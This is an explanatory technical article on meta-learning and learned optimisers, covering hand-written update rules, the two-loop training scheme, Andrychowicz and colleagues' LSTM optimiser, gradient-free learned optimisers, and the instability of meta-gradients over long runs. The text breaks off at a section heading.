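# Learning to learn by gradient descent: learned optimisers, meta-reinforcement learning, and why neither recovers an animal's learning rule

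## What is a learning rule, and what does it mean to learn one?

A learning rule, or update rule, is a function that turns a learner's experience into a change in the learner. In an artificial neural network, the rule changes the parameters, the numbers that set how strongly each unit drives the next. In an animal, most neuroscientists believe, it mainly changes the strength of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. For most of the history of machine learning, people wrote the rules by hand. Meta-learning, also called learning to learn, means training the rule itself, usually by applying it to many tasks and adjusting it until learners that use it do well. Neuroscientists now use similar algorithms to fit similar equations to the behaviour and brain activity of animals.

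One goal of this work is to find a rule that lets a learner improve quickly on the tasks the rule's designers care about. The other is to find the rule that a given learner, such as a mouse, actually uses, whether or not it is a good one.

### Update rules written by hand

Training a network starts from a loss, a single number $f(\theta)$ that measures how badly the network does when its parameters are $\theta$. The gradient $\nabla f(\theta)$ is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way down its own slope:

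$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\, g_t, \qquad g_t = \nabla f(\theta_t)$$

The constant $\alpha$ is the step size, or learning rate. If the loss is $\theta^2$ and $\theta$ is 3, the slope is 6, and a step size of 0.1 takes $\theta$ to 2.4. For large datasets, stochastic gradient descent computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples at each step, so $g_t$ is a noisy estimate of the true slope.

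Plain gradient descent has no memory. Momentum adds one, a decaying sum of past gradients:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\, m_t$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, a gradient that keeps pointing the same way builds up to a step ten times as long as gradient descent would take, while one that flips sign at every step mostly cancels out.

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

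$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

Both averages start at zero and so come out too small at first. Adam corrects for this by dividing each by one minus its decay rate to the power $t$, which gives $\hat m_t = m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)$ and $\hat v_t = v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)$. Then it takes the step

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

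where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. By default Kingma and Ba set the step size to 0.001 and $\epsilon$ to a hundred-millionth, with a decay rate of 0.9 for the average of the gradient and 0.999 for the average of its square, which therefore has a much longer memory. Because the gradient appears both above and below the line, its scale cancels: multiply the loss by 100 and gradient descent takes steps 100 times as long, while Adam's hardly change. The ratio also works as a crude measure of signal against noise. Where successive gradients agree, it is close to plus or minus one and the parameter moves by about $\alpha$. Where they disagree, the top averages out towards zero, the bottom does not, and the parameter barely moves. Adam is no museum piece, either: *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still counts it among the most commonly used optimisers of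 its kind in deep learning.

All three methods have the same form. Li and Malik (2016), in *Learning to Optimize*, wrote an optimiser as a function that takes the history of gradients and loss values so far and returns the next step. In symbols, with $u$ for the update function and $\phi$ for whatever constants it contains,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + u(g_1, \dots, g_t;\, \phi)$$

Gradient descent has one number in $\phi$, momentum has two, and Adam has four. Anyone who has tried several step sizes and kept the best has already adjusted a learning rule based on its results, but only within a very small family of rules. The family becomes enormous if $u$ is a neural network and $\phi$ is its weights. Such a network is called a learned optimiser, and the model whose parameters it changes is called the optimisee.

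### Learning from reward, and learning at a synapse

Gradient descent needs a loss with a slope that someone can compute. In reinforcement learning the learner (the agent) has only rewards to go on, and they depend on an environment whose workings it does not know. At each moment the agent observes a state and picks an action according to its policy, a function from states to the probabilities of actions. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the total reward the agent expects from there on. The reward prediction error, $\delta$, is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. In the simplest case, where an action brings its reward at once, the update is

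$$\delta = r - V, \qquad V \leftarrow V + \alpha\, \delta$$

An agent that expected a reward of 0.5 and received 1 has an error of 0.5, and with a learning rate of 0.1 it will expect 0.55 next time. When rewards may come much later, the agent computes the error as $\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, where $r$ is the reward just received, $V(s)$ and $V(s')$ are its estimates of future reward from the current and next states, and $\gamma$, at most one, discounts the future. This is temporal-difference learning. Javed, Sharifnassab and Sutton (2024), in *SwiftTD*, call it the dominant way to learn predictions from a continuing stream of data. The same error can train the policy by making an action more likely when it turned out better than expected.

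A plasticity rule is a learning rule for a synapse. The classic example goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection grows stronger when the cell on one side repeatedly helps to fire the cell on the other. With $x$ for the activity of the sending cell, $y$ for that of the receiving cell and $w$ for the strength of the synapse, the usual modern form is

$$\Delta w = \eta\, x\, y$$

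If both activities are positive, Hebb's rule can only increase the strength, so modellers often add a decay term, $-\lambda w$. Many also multiply the product $xy$ by a reward signal, so that a synapse changes only when the outcome was better or worse than expected. Hebb's rule uses only information available at the synapse itself, whereas in a deep network the gradient of a loss for one connection depends on the strengths of many others downstream. To explain why synapses get so much attention, *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* (2023) points out that many of them are easy to modify, that the changes can last a long time, and that researchers have associated such changes with memory, conditioning and recovery from stroke.

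### Two loops

Training a rule takes two nested processes of learning. The inner loop is ordinary learning on one task: start a learner off, apply the rule for some number of steps, and see how well the learner does. The outer loop repeats this over many tasks and adjusts the rule. What the outer loop adjusts are the meta-parameters, the $\phi$ of the update function above. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, wrote the outer objective as an average over a distribution of tasks. For an inner loop of $T$ steps it reads

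$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim p(f)}\big[\, f(\theta_T(f, \phi))\, \big]$$

Here $p(f)$ is the distribution of tasks from which meta-training samples, and $\theta_T(f,\phi)$ is the learner's final parameters on task $f$ when it uses the rule with meta-parameters $\phi$. The sequence of inner steps is called an unroll, and its length $T$ is the horizon. If every step is differentiable, the chain rule gives the derivative of $L$ with respect to $\phi$, called the meta-gradient, and the outer loop can itself be gradient descent. The outer loop can also use evolutionary search or reinforcement learning. Li and Malik used reinforcement learning, treating the optimiser as a policy whose actions are steps.

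A toy case shows how a learned rule depends on the task distribution. Every task is to minimise a bowl, $f(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}c\,\theta^2$, with some curvature $c$, and the rule is gradient descent with a single meta-parameter, the step size $\alpha$. One step takes $\theta$ to $(1 - \alpha c)\,\theta$. If all the training tasks have $c = 10$, the outer loop will settle on $\alpha = 0.1$, which reaches the bottom of any such bowl in one step, as fast as any rule could. On a shallower bowl with $c = 1$, the same rule still has about a third of the distance left after ten steps. If the bowl is steeper, with $c = 30$, the rule diverges, because each step lands on the far side at twice the distance from the bottom. A learned rule's meta-generalisation is how well it works on tasks, model sizes and run lengths outside its training.

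Some narrowness of this kind is unavoidable. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite Wolpert and Macready's "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method of combinatorial optimisation beats random search on average over all possible problems. A rule can only do better on particular kinds of problem, and in meta-learning the task distribution determines which. Researchers who borrow from biology still use the two-loop scheme. In *AutoHebb* (2026), the outer loop sets a network's fixed weights together with the learning rate and decay term of a Hebbian rule, and in the inner loop that rule changes the remaining connections.

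### Three things called learning to learn

Researchers use "learning to learn" for at least three arrangements, which differ in what the outer loop trains and what changes during the inner loop.

The most literal kind of learned learning rule is an explicit update function with trainable parameters $\phi$. The outer loop trains $\phi$, and in the inner loop the function updates the parameters of another model, as Adam would. Examples include the optimiser that Andrychowicz and colleagues built from a small recurrent network, and plasticity rules with adjustable coefficients.

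A recurrent network, which feeds some of its activity back into itself at each step, can also learn through changes in that activity. Suppose it receives, along with each new question, the correct answer to the previous one. After training on enough different tasks, it will get better at a new task as examples come in, even if its weights stay fixed, because its activity accumulates evidence about that task. The learning rule is implicit in the trained weights rather than written as a formula. RL², the best-known version for reinforcement learning, works this way.

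These two arrangements are more alike than they look, since the update function may itself be a recurrent network with a memory. They differ in whether the output is used to change another model or as the answer to the task. Chen, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) remark in *Learning to Learn without Gradient Descent by Gradient Descent* that learning to learn with neural networks blurs the classical distinction between a model and an algorithm.

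The remaining arrangement leaves the learning rule alone and learns a good place to start. In model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, train the initial parameters $\theta$ of an ordinary network. The inner loop takes one or a few plain gradient steps on task $i$, for example $\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla f_i(\theta)$, using only a handful of examples. The outer loop then measures the loss at $\theta_i'$ on fresh examples from the same task and changes $\theta$, the starting point, so as to lower that loss summed over tasks. Since $\theta_i'$ already contains a gradient, the outer step needs a gradient of a gradient. MAML adds no new parameters, and the rule in its inner loop is gradient descent before and after meta-training. It can make learning very fast, but someone who wants to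 know what a learned learning rule looks like will find nothing new in it. (Finn and colleagues do allow the step size to be learned too, and to that extent the rule changes.)

### The ideas before 2016

Most of these ideas are decades old. Psychologists have written about learning to learn since at least the 1930s. In machine learning, the usual starting point is Jürgen Schmidhuber's thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), which argued that a system should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it. The thesis used evolution as the outer process. Its experiments were limited, and Schmidhuber conceded that the computers available to him were much less powerful than the idea required.

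Around 1990 Yoshua Bengio, Samy Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier proposed tuning a synaptic plasticity rule by gradient descent or genetic algorithms. *Learning a synaptic learning rule* treated the rule as a function with a few adjustable parameters that took only local inputs and was the same at many neurons. Their later paper, *On the Search for New Learning Rules for ANNs* (1995), tuned rules on one set of tasks and evaluated them on another, an early test of meta-generalisation. The group wanted rules that were biologically plausible and let networks learn difficult tasks. Biology constrained the form of the rule, but rules within that constraint were selected by task performance, and the method did not require recordings from any animal.

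Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, proved that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate most of the learning algorithms then in use. They demonstrated the construction by converting a network trained by backpropagation (the standard method for computing gradients in a layered network) into one whose weights never change. A system can therefore learn without changing any of its synapses, which makes it hard to infer a plasticity rule from the mere fact that an animal improves. Cotter and Conwell (1991), in *Learning algorithms and fixed dynamics*, concluded that understanding a real nervous system may require finding the values of fixed parameters spread throughout it.

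Schmidhuber, meanwhile, had turned to gradient descent. *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (Schmidhuber, 1991) used one slowly changing network to make rapid changes to the weights of a second. *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992) described the same scheme. In one version, the change to each connection was the product of two outputs of the slow network, much like Hebb's rule. The experiments were small and tested memory more than learning. In one, the system had to remember in which of three slots a driver had parked a car, and it managed this within 6,000 time steps. *A Neural Network that Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels* (Schmidhuber, 1993) then described a single network that could read and rewrite all of its own weights, including the weights that did the rewriting. Gradient descent still chose the initial weights, because the standard for judging self-modifications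 has to come from outside the system. The paper showed that such a network was possible but reported no experiments, and Schmidhuber expected the error surface to be full of local minima, places where gradient descent gets stuck.

Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001) made recurrent learners practical in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*. They started from the fixed-weight theorem, which shows that a recurrent network can contain a learning algorithm. They reasoned that a recurrent network with random weights already contains a very bad one, which ordinary gradient descent on the weights should improve. The training data must contain examples from many different functions, presented one function after another, with the previous correct answer among the inputs. Of the architectures they tried, only the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which has special cells for holding information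 over long stretches, succeeded fully. After a switch to a different function, the trained network needed about ten examples to learn one of the sixteen logical functions of two inputs, such as AND and XOR, and about 35 to learn a quadratic function of two variables.

Younger and colleagues also examined what the trained networks held in memory. The network for logical functions had given each of the sixteen functions a four-digit binary code in its memory cells. Its "learning" therefore consisted of identifying which of the sixteen it was facing, and it had almost certainly met them all, since meta-training had drawn from that set a hundred times. The quadratic learner worked less like a lookup. It kept continuous values in memory, along with a signal that shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples so far, which Younger and colleagues interpreted as a way of giving early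 errors more influence. Apart from these observations, they found the rules very hard to extract from the weights.

These networks had a few dozen units and learned functions of two variables. Using the same approach to train other neural networks required producing updates for tens of thousands of parameters at once, which was infeasible with a single fully connected recurrent network.

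## How can gradient descent train an optimiser?

Andrychowicz and colleagues avoided the size problem by running one very small recurrent network separately on every parameter of the optimisee. They trained this network by gradient descent to reduce the optimisee's loss quickly.

### What the outer loop minimises

Their update rule is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the step itself. (In the formulas for momentum and Adam the same letter stood for the gradient, which is now $\nabla_t$.) A recurrent network $m$ with weights $\phi$ takes in the gradient and its own memory state $h_t$, and returns the step and a new state:

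$$(g_t,\, h_{t+1}) = m(\nabla_t,\, h_t,\, \phi)$$

Gradient descent is the special case in which $m$ returns $-\alpha\nabla_t$ regardless of its memory. The set-up doesn't force the network to move downhill, however. With random initial weights its steps are useless, and it can learn to move against the gradient only from the losses that result.

The outer objective adds up the losses along a run of $T$ steps, each with a weight $w_t$ of zero or more, and averages over tasks:

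$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_f\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, f(\theta_t)\Big]$$

With $w_T = 1$ and all the other weights at zero, this is the average final loss again. Andrychowicz and colleagues set every weight to 1 instead, because they wanted to train the optimiser on short pieces of a run. With only the final loss, a piece that stops before the last step would contribute nothing to the objective, so its derivative would be zero. Chen and colleagues make the same complaint, calling the information in the final loss "temporally very sparse".

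Training on the summed loss instead of the final loss changes which optimiser counts as good. Suppose one optimiser brings the loss from 1 to 0.3 within ten steps and then gets stuck, while another makes no progress for ninety steps and then drops to 0.1. The second ends with the better model, but the first has a much lower summed loss.

Later researchers have not agreed on the weights. In *Learning Gradient Descent*, Lv, Jiang and Li (2017) put all the weight on the last step and found that their optimiser did slightly better that way. In *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize*, Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017) averaged the logarithm of the loss over the run. On a logarithmic scale, a fall from 0.01 to 0.001 counts as much as a fall from 1 to 0.1, so late progress is rewarded while every step still provides a training signal. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky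 (2026) went back to the plain average of the loss.

### A step size that trains itself

The whole procedure fits into an example with one meta-parameter. Each task is again a bowl, $f(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}a\theta^2$, where $a$ is 1 or 3 with equal chance. Every run starts at $\theta_0 = 1$, and the rule is gradient descent with step size $\phi$. The gradient at the start is $a$, so one inner step leads to $\theta_1 = 1 - a\phi$, where the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}a(1-a\phi)^2$. Averaging over the two bowls gives

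$$L(\phi) = \tfrac{1}{4}(1-\phi)^2 + \tfrac{3}{4}(1-3\phi)^2, \qquad \frac{dL}{d\phi} = 14\phi - 5$$

The outer loop starts at $\phi = 0$, where the rule does nothing. The meta-gradient there is $-5$, so with an outer learning rate of 0.05 the first update raises the step size $\phi$ to 0.25. The meta-gradient is then $-1.5$, which takes $\phi$ to 0.325, and the next update takes it to 0.3475. The updates converge to $5/14$, or about 0.357, where the meta-gradient is zero. At that step size, the average loss after one step is about 0.11, down from 1 at $\phi = 0$.

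(In practice the outer loop samples tasks instead of averaging over all of them. At $\phi = 0.25$ it would get a meta-gradient of $-0.75$ if it drew the shallow bowl and $-2.25$ if it drew the steep one, so the path would be noisier.)

The best step size would be $1/3$ for the steep bowl alone and 1 for the shallow one alone. The outer loop settles on a compromise very close to $1/3$, because a poorly chosen step size increases the loss far more on the steep bowl.

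A more flexible rule could beat this compromise without learning anything useful. Since every run starts at 1, a rule that ignores the gradient and always subtracts 1 reaches the bottom of both bowls in a single step. If a run started at 2, the same step would only get halfway. An outer loop that trains a network with thousands of weights can find such shortcuts wherever the training tasks allow them.

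### The dropped term

With two inner steps there is a complication. Changing $\phi$ changes where the first step lands, and this in turn changes the gradient that the rule receives at the second step. A correct meta-gradient includes that effect. To compute it one needs the derivative of a gradient, that is, second derivatives of $f$. Andrychowicz and colleagues left it out, treating the gradients the optimiser receives as if they did not depend on the optimiser:

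$$\frac{\partial \nabla_t}{\partial \phi} = 0$$

Take the steep bowl, $a = 3$, with $\phi = 0.25$. The parameter goes from 1 to 0.25 to 0.0625. In general $\theta_2 = (1-3\phi)^2$, so the true derivative is

$$\frac{d\theta_2}{d\phi} = -6(1-3\phi) = -1.5$$

If we treat the two gradients along the way, 3 and 0.75, as constants, then $\theta_2 = 1 - \phi\,(3 + 0.75)$, and its derivative with respect to $\phi$ is $-3.75$. This leaves out a term of $+2.25$, which arises because a larger $\phi$ would bring $\theta_1$ closer to the bottom, where the slope is gentler, making the second gradient smaller.

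Here the approximation is two and a half times too large but has the right sign. At $\phi = 0.5$ the sign is wrong. The first step overshoots to $-0.5$ and the second returns to 0.25. The true derivative of $\theta_2$ with respect to $\phi$ is $+3$, so the step size should decrease, but the approximate derivative is $-1.5$, which implies that it should increase. In this small example, summing the losses at $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ gives the approximate meta-gradient the right sign at every step size, because the first gradient does not depend on $\phi$ and the derivative of the loss at $\theta_1$ is therefore exact. This is not guaranteed to hold for long training runs of a neural network.

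Wichrowska and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the 2016 paper, attribute the omission to limitations of Torch, the software used at the time. They computed the full derivative in TensorFlow. Some evidence that the term matters comes from few-shot learning, where a model must learn a new task from a handful of examples. In *Stateless Neural Meta-Learning using Second-Order Gradients*, Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn (2021) restored the term to an existing learned optimiser that had dropped it, and accuracy rose by 1 to 6%. They also changed the optimiser's inputs and the number of updates, so the term may not account for all of the gain. In a cleaner comparison, they tested a simple optimiser of their own on fitting sine waves, and it did clearly worse without second derivatives.

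MAML, which learns a starting point, loses little when it drops its second derivatives, and Huisman and colleagues explain why a learned optimiser loses more. If the loss surface is reasonably smooth, the gradient at the end of a MAML run still points towards good parameters for the task, so moving the starting point that way does no great harm. With a learned optimiser, each step affects the inputs to the next, and without the second derivatives the outer loop has no information about that dependence.

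### Training on pieces of a run

Backpropagation through time treats the run as one deep network, with a layer for each inner step, and applies the chain rule from the last step back to the first. The computer has to keep every intermediate result until the backward pass reaches it, so memory use grows with the length of the run.

Andrychowicz and colleagues used a truncated version. For a run of 100 steps with an unroll of 20, as Lv and colleagues describe it in their reproduction, the procedure is:

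1. Start a fresh optimisee and let the optimiser train it for 20 steps.
2. Add up the 20 losses, backpropagate through those steps only, and update $\phi$.
3. Carry the optimisee's parameters and the optimiser's memory over to the next 20 steps, treating both as given.
4. After five such pieces, discard the optimisee and start another.

One run thus yields five outer updates, and $\phi$ changes during the run. However, the outer loop cannot connect a step with anything that happens after its own piece ends. If an early step brings quick progress but causes problems at step 60, the meta-gradient reflects only the quick progress. Moudgil and colleagues also cut runs into pieces, of 50 steps each, but they use a different estimator that corrects the resulting bias. With longer pieces, the meta-gradient can explode or vanish. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2020) proved in *Guarantees for Tuning the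 Step Size using a Learning-to-Learn Approach* that this can happen even for a single step size on a quadratic bowl.

### One small network for every parameter

The network in the 2016 paper is a two-layer LSTM with 20 units in each layer and roughly 5,000 weights. It takes the gradient for one parameter of the optimisee and outputs the step for that parameter. Every parameter gets its own copy of the network. The copies share the weights $\phi$, but each keeps its own memory, so two parameters with different gradient histories will move differently. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this design coordinatewise.

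A standard small classifier for 28-by-28-pixel images, with one hidden layer of 20 units and ten outputs, has about 16,000 parameters. A fully connected recurrent network with one unit per parameter would need about 250 million weights for its internal connections alone. The coordinatewise optimiser still needs only 5,000 weights, and it works unchanged on an optimisee of any size. However, it doesn't save memory. Each of its 40 LSTM units stores two numbers, so it stores 80 numbers for every parameter it trains, while Adam stores two.

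Adam is also coordinatewise, so neither optimiser can account for how parameters interact, for instance when two of them need to move together along a narrow valley in the loss. In an appendix, Andrychowicz and colleagues describe ways for the copies to share information. The simplest averages some of the memory cells across all the parameters at each step. A more elaborate design adds a shared external memory, which in theory would let the optimiser imitate BFGS, a classical method that estimates the loss's curvature from successive gradients.

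The optimiser's inputs also needed adjusting, because gradients in different layers of a network can differ by orders of magnitude. Neural networks tend to respond little to small variations in some inputs when others are large. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore split each gradient into two inputs, its sign and a tenth of the natural logarithm of its magnitude. Gradients of 0.001 and 1,000 become $-0.69$ and $+0.69$, each with a sign of $+1$. For magnitudes below about 0.00005, they used a linear formula instead, because the logarithm tends to minus infinity as the gradient approaches zero. Multiplying all the gradients by a suitable constant worked nearly as well.

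### The experiments of 2016

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared their optimiser with four standard methods: stochastic gradient descent, Adam, RMSprop and Nesterov's accelerated gradient. They tuned each competitor's learning rate for each problem and left the other settings at their defaults. They also used Adam in the outer loop to train the LSTM.

The easiest test used random quadratic functions of ten variables, $f(\theta) = \|W\theta - y\|^2$, with the entries of $W$ and $y$ drawn from a normal distribution. The optimiser was trained on some of these functions for 100 steps each, in unrolls of 20 steps, and was then tested on new functions from the same distribution. It beat all the standard methods by a wide margin.

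The next task was to train the small classifier just described to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Its hidden units used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any input to a value between 0 and 1. The run length and unrolls were the same as before, and the learned optimiser again clearly performed best. But the task distribution was extremely narrow. Only the initial weights and the random batches of images changed between runs, so the optimiser had been trained on the same network and dataset on which it was tested. A fair measure of the compute it used would also include all those training runs.

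The tests with altered networks are therefore more informative. Without further training, the optimiser still beat the standard methods on a network with 40 hidden units instead of 20, and on one with a second hidden layer. It also stayed ahead when Andrychowicz and colleagues let it run for 200 steps. But it failed when they replaced the sigmoid with the ReLU, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. They attributed the failure to the changed learning dynamics.

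Lv and colleagues measured the failure when they reproduced the optimiser. On the original sigmoid network it reached a loss of 0.24, against 0.31 for Adam. With the ReLU it reached only 1.05, against Adam's 0.28. With the ELU, another common activation function, it ended at 13.51, against 0.26. The optimiser also failed on long runs, even on the network it had trained on. It stopped making progress after about 400 steps, and then the loss rose steeply.

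They argued that such an optimiser learns the right step size for its training task when it should learn how to find the right step size. They therefore multiplied each parameter of the training task by a random factor, between about 1/20 and 20, so that no fixed step size would work. They also normalised the optimiser's input gradients as Adam does, and added a simple convex function to the training task. Their optimiser reached a loss of 0.27 on the ReLU network, although it too had trained only on the sigmoid one for 100 steps. Its loss was still falling after 10,000 steps, but well-tuned standard methods had overtaken it by then. In their control experiments, the random scaling made the most difference. So the 2016 failure was at least partly due to the tasks used for training, and a coordinatewise LSTM was capable of better.

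A learned optimiser can also work on a network with ReLUs if it is trained on one. Andrychowicz and colleagues showed this with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their network used ReLUs throughout and had three convolutional layers (which apply the same small filters all over an image) and one fully connected layer. The two kinds of layer behave too differently for one shared LSTM to work well, so they trained a separate LSTM for each. The pair trained the network much faster than the standard methods did. Its lead was greatest when the network had to distinguish only two or five of the classes, and shrank very little when the optimiser had been trained only on images from the other classes.

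The last experiment was neural art, in which a program repaints a photograph in the style of a given picture. The optimisee's parameters are the pixels of the new image, and the loss combines mismatches in content and style with a penalty for roughness. Each pair of photograph and style is a separate optimisation problem, which makes a more natural task distribution than repeatedly training one network. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained the optimiser with a single style and 1,800 photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, for 128 steps in unrolls of 32. It outperformed the standard methods on new photographs. It still did very well when they changed the style and, at the same time, doubled the resolution, which raised the number of parameters from 12,288 to 49,152.

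Plots of individual steps from this experiment show the learned optimiser taking larger steps than Adam would have from the same point. It also used something like momentum, apparently with a shorter memory than Adam's.

### Does an optimiser have to specialise?

Andrychowicz and colleagues cited the No Free Lunch theorems to argue that an optimiser has to specialise. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, assume a finite set of candidate solutions, each with a score. A search method tries one new candidate at a time, knowing only the scores of those it has already tried. Averaged over every possible assignment of scores to candidates, any two methods perform equally well by any measure of performance, because when all assignments are equally likely, the scores found so far carry no information about the rest. Similarly, if a prize is equally likely to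 be in any of four boxes, finding it takes an average of two and a half openings, whatever order the boxes are opened in.

Real problems are seldom like the boxes. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, discuss a sharper version of the theorem. If every problem in a set is equally likely, all methods tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any problem's costs among the candidates always gives a problem in the set. The boxes meet this condition. A set of problems in which neighbouring candidates never differ by the full range of costs does not, because shuffling could put the lowest cost next to the highest. Training by gradient descent makes sense only if small changes to the parameters usually make small changes to the loss, so neural networks already fall outside the theorem's conditions. Gradient descent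 also uses slopes, which the methods in the theorem never receive.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, warns that the non-uniform distribution of real problems does not by itself justify any particular algorithm. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the distribution of problems it will meet, and somebody has to argue for that alignment or demonstrate it. Meta-training is a way to align an algorithm with a sample of problems.

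So the theorems support a weak version of the argument. An optimiser has to assume something about its problems, but the assumption could be as broad as "the loss is fairly smooth" rather than as narrow as "the hidden units are sigmoids". Only experiments can show how broadly one learned rule can work, and later rules have generalised more widely than the 2016 optimiser did. The rule that Moudgil and colleagues trained on tiny images remained stable on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reports a rule that was trained on runs of 160 steps and still worked at 250,000 steps.

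### Optimising without gradients

The same outer loop can train an optimiser that never receives a gradient. In many problems there is none to be had. Someone choosing the settings of a training run, such as its learning rate and the number of layers, can try a combination and see how well the model does, but cannot compute a slope. Chen and colleagues trained recurrent networks for this case. At each step the network receives the last point it proposed, $x_{t-1}$, and the value found there, $y_{t-1}$, and proposes another:

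$$(h_t,\, x_t) = \mathrm{RNN}_\phi(h_{t-1},\, x_{t-1},\, y_{t-1})$$

Chen and colleagues called the method "learning to learn without gradient descent by gradient descent", a phrase Andrychowicz and colleagues had used for the synaptic rules of the Bengios and Cloutier. Only the outer loop uses gradient descent. It needs the slope of $f$ to work out how a change in $\phi$ would affect the values $f(x_t)$, so the functions used in meta-training must be differentiable, though those optimised later need not be. Chen and colleagues drew their training functions from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, which in the form they used can generate any number of smooth random functions.

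Without a slope to follow, an optimiser has to explore, and here the choice of outer objective made a visible difference. Networks trained on the plain sum of function values explored too little and often missed the lowest point. Chen and colleagues got better results by rewarding improvement, giving credit at each step only for the amount by which the new value beat the best one so far:

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\big\{f(x_t) - \min_{i<t} f(x_i),\; 0\big\}\Big]$$

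Under this objective a bad guess costs nothing beyond the step it uses up, so the network can afford to try distant points.

The competitors were three established packages, Spearmint, TPE and SMAC, which build a statistical model of the function and use it to choose each new point. On functions from the training distribution, Spearmint was among the best when it had the true settings of the Gaussian process, but the learned optimisers did better once there were six or more variables. They were also competitive on functions unlike those in training, including standard test functions, a simple control problem and the tuning of several machine-learning models. They were far faster too, taking a tenth of a second or less to propose 100 points on one two-variable test function, while Spearmint needed 1,239 seconds and the other two packages about 16. This speed is of little use when each trial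 is slow, as in the experiment where testing one combination of settings took at least 16 hours on a graphics processor, but it could matter for decisions in real time.

This design is less flexible than the coordinatewise one in that it needs a separate network for each number of input variables. It was also competitive only on runs no longer than those it was trained on. Chen and colleagues began training with runs of 10 steps and gradually lengthened them to 100, and they reported that training on much longer runs was difficult.

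## Why is a learned optimiser hard to train for long runs?

Andrychowicz, Lv, Chen and their colleagues all trained their optimisers on runs of about 100 steps, but a network in practical use trains for tens of thousands. It is hard to train an optimiser on runs that long because the meta-gradient can grow so large that it is useless. Cutting the run into short pieces keeps the meta-gradient small, but favours optimisers that make quick gains and then stall.

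### One factor per step

Suppose the rule is gradient descent with step size $\phi$. A change in $\phi$ moves the parameters at the first step, and every later step then stretches or shrinks that displacement. On a bowl with curvature $a$, each step multiplies it by $1 - \phi a$. For a general loss, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, give the full derivative of the final loss:

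$$\frac{d f(\theta_T)}{d\phi} = -\nabla_T^{\top} \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \Big[\prod_{j=i+1}^{T-1} (I - \phi H_j)\Big] \nabla_i$$

Here $\nabla_i$ is the gradient at step $i$, $H_j$ is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature) at step $j$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The term for the first step contains one factor for every step that follows. If each factor stretches the displacement by 1.5, a hundred of them stretch it by about $4 \times 10^{17}$. If each factor halves it, a hundred of them leave about $10^{-30}$ of it.

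On a single bowl, a factor larger than 1 in size means that the run diverges, so a huge meta-gradient is a sign of a real problem. The loss of a neural network also has ridges, where the curvature is negative and $1 - \phi H$ is greater than 1. Two runs that start close together near a ridge can end in different valleys, so the meta-gradient can be huge even if both runs reach a good loss.

Metz and colleagues show this with a function of one variable, $w^2(w-3)(w-4)$, which has one valley at 0 and a deeper one near 3.5. They start at $-1.2$ and use gradient descent with momentum. With little momentum the run settles in the first valley, with more it reaches the second, and with more still it swings between the two before settling in one. The loss after a few steps depends smoothly on the momentum, but after many steps it has near-vertical cliffs at the momentum values where the final valley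 changes. The derivative on a cliff is enormous and doesn't indicate what the loss is a little further away. Real networks behave similarly. When Metz and colleagues trained a small one with Adam for 40 steps, using learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, the runs began alike and ended with very different parameters.

In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) attribute this difficulty to chaos, the exponential growth of small differences, which they also find in robot simulations and molecular dynamics. They tested a learned optimiser on a fixed batch of images, so that nothing in the run was random, and the outer loss was still jagged in places once the runs were long enough. However, they had picked the clearest of ten cases, and the loss was flat and smooth along many other directions through the optimiser's weights. The variance of the meta-gradient grew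 modestly at some settings of the weights and exponentially at others. Averaging over more samples doesn't solve the problem, because the noise falls only with the square root of the number of samples.

Backpropagation through a whole run can still work if the run is short. *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020) used no truncation, which limited its runs to 200 steps.

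### Short pieces favour quick gains

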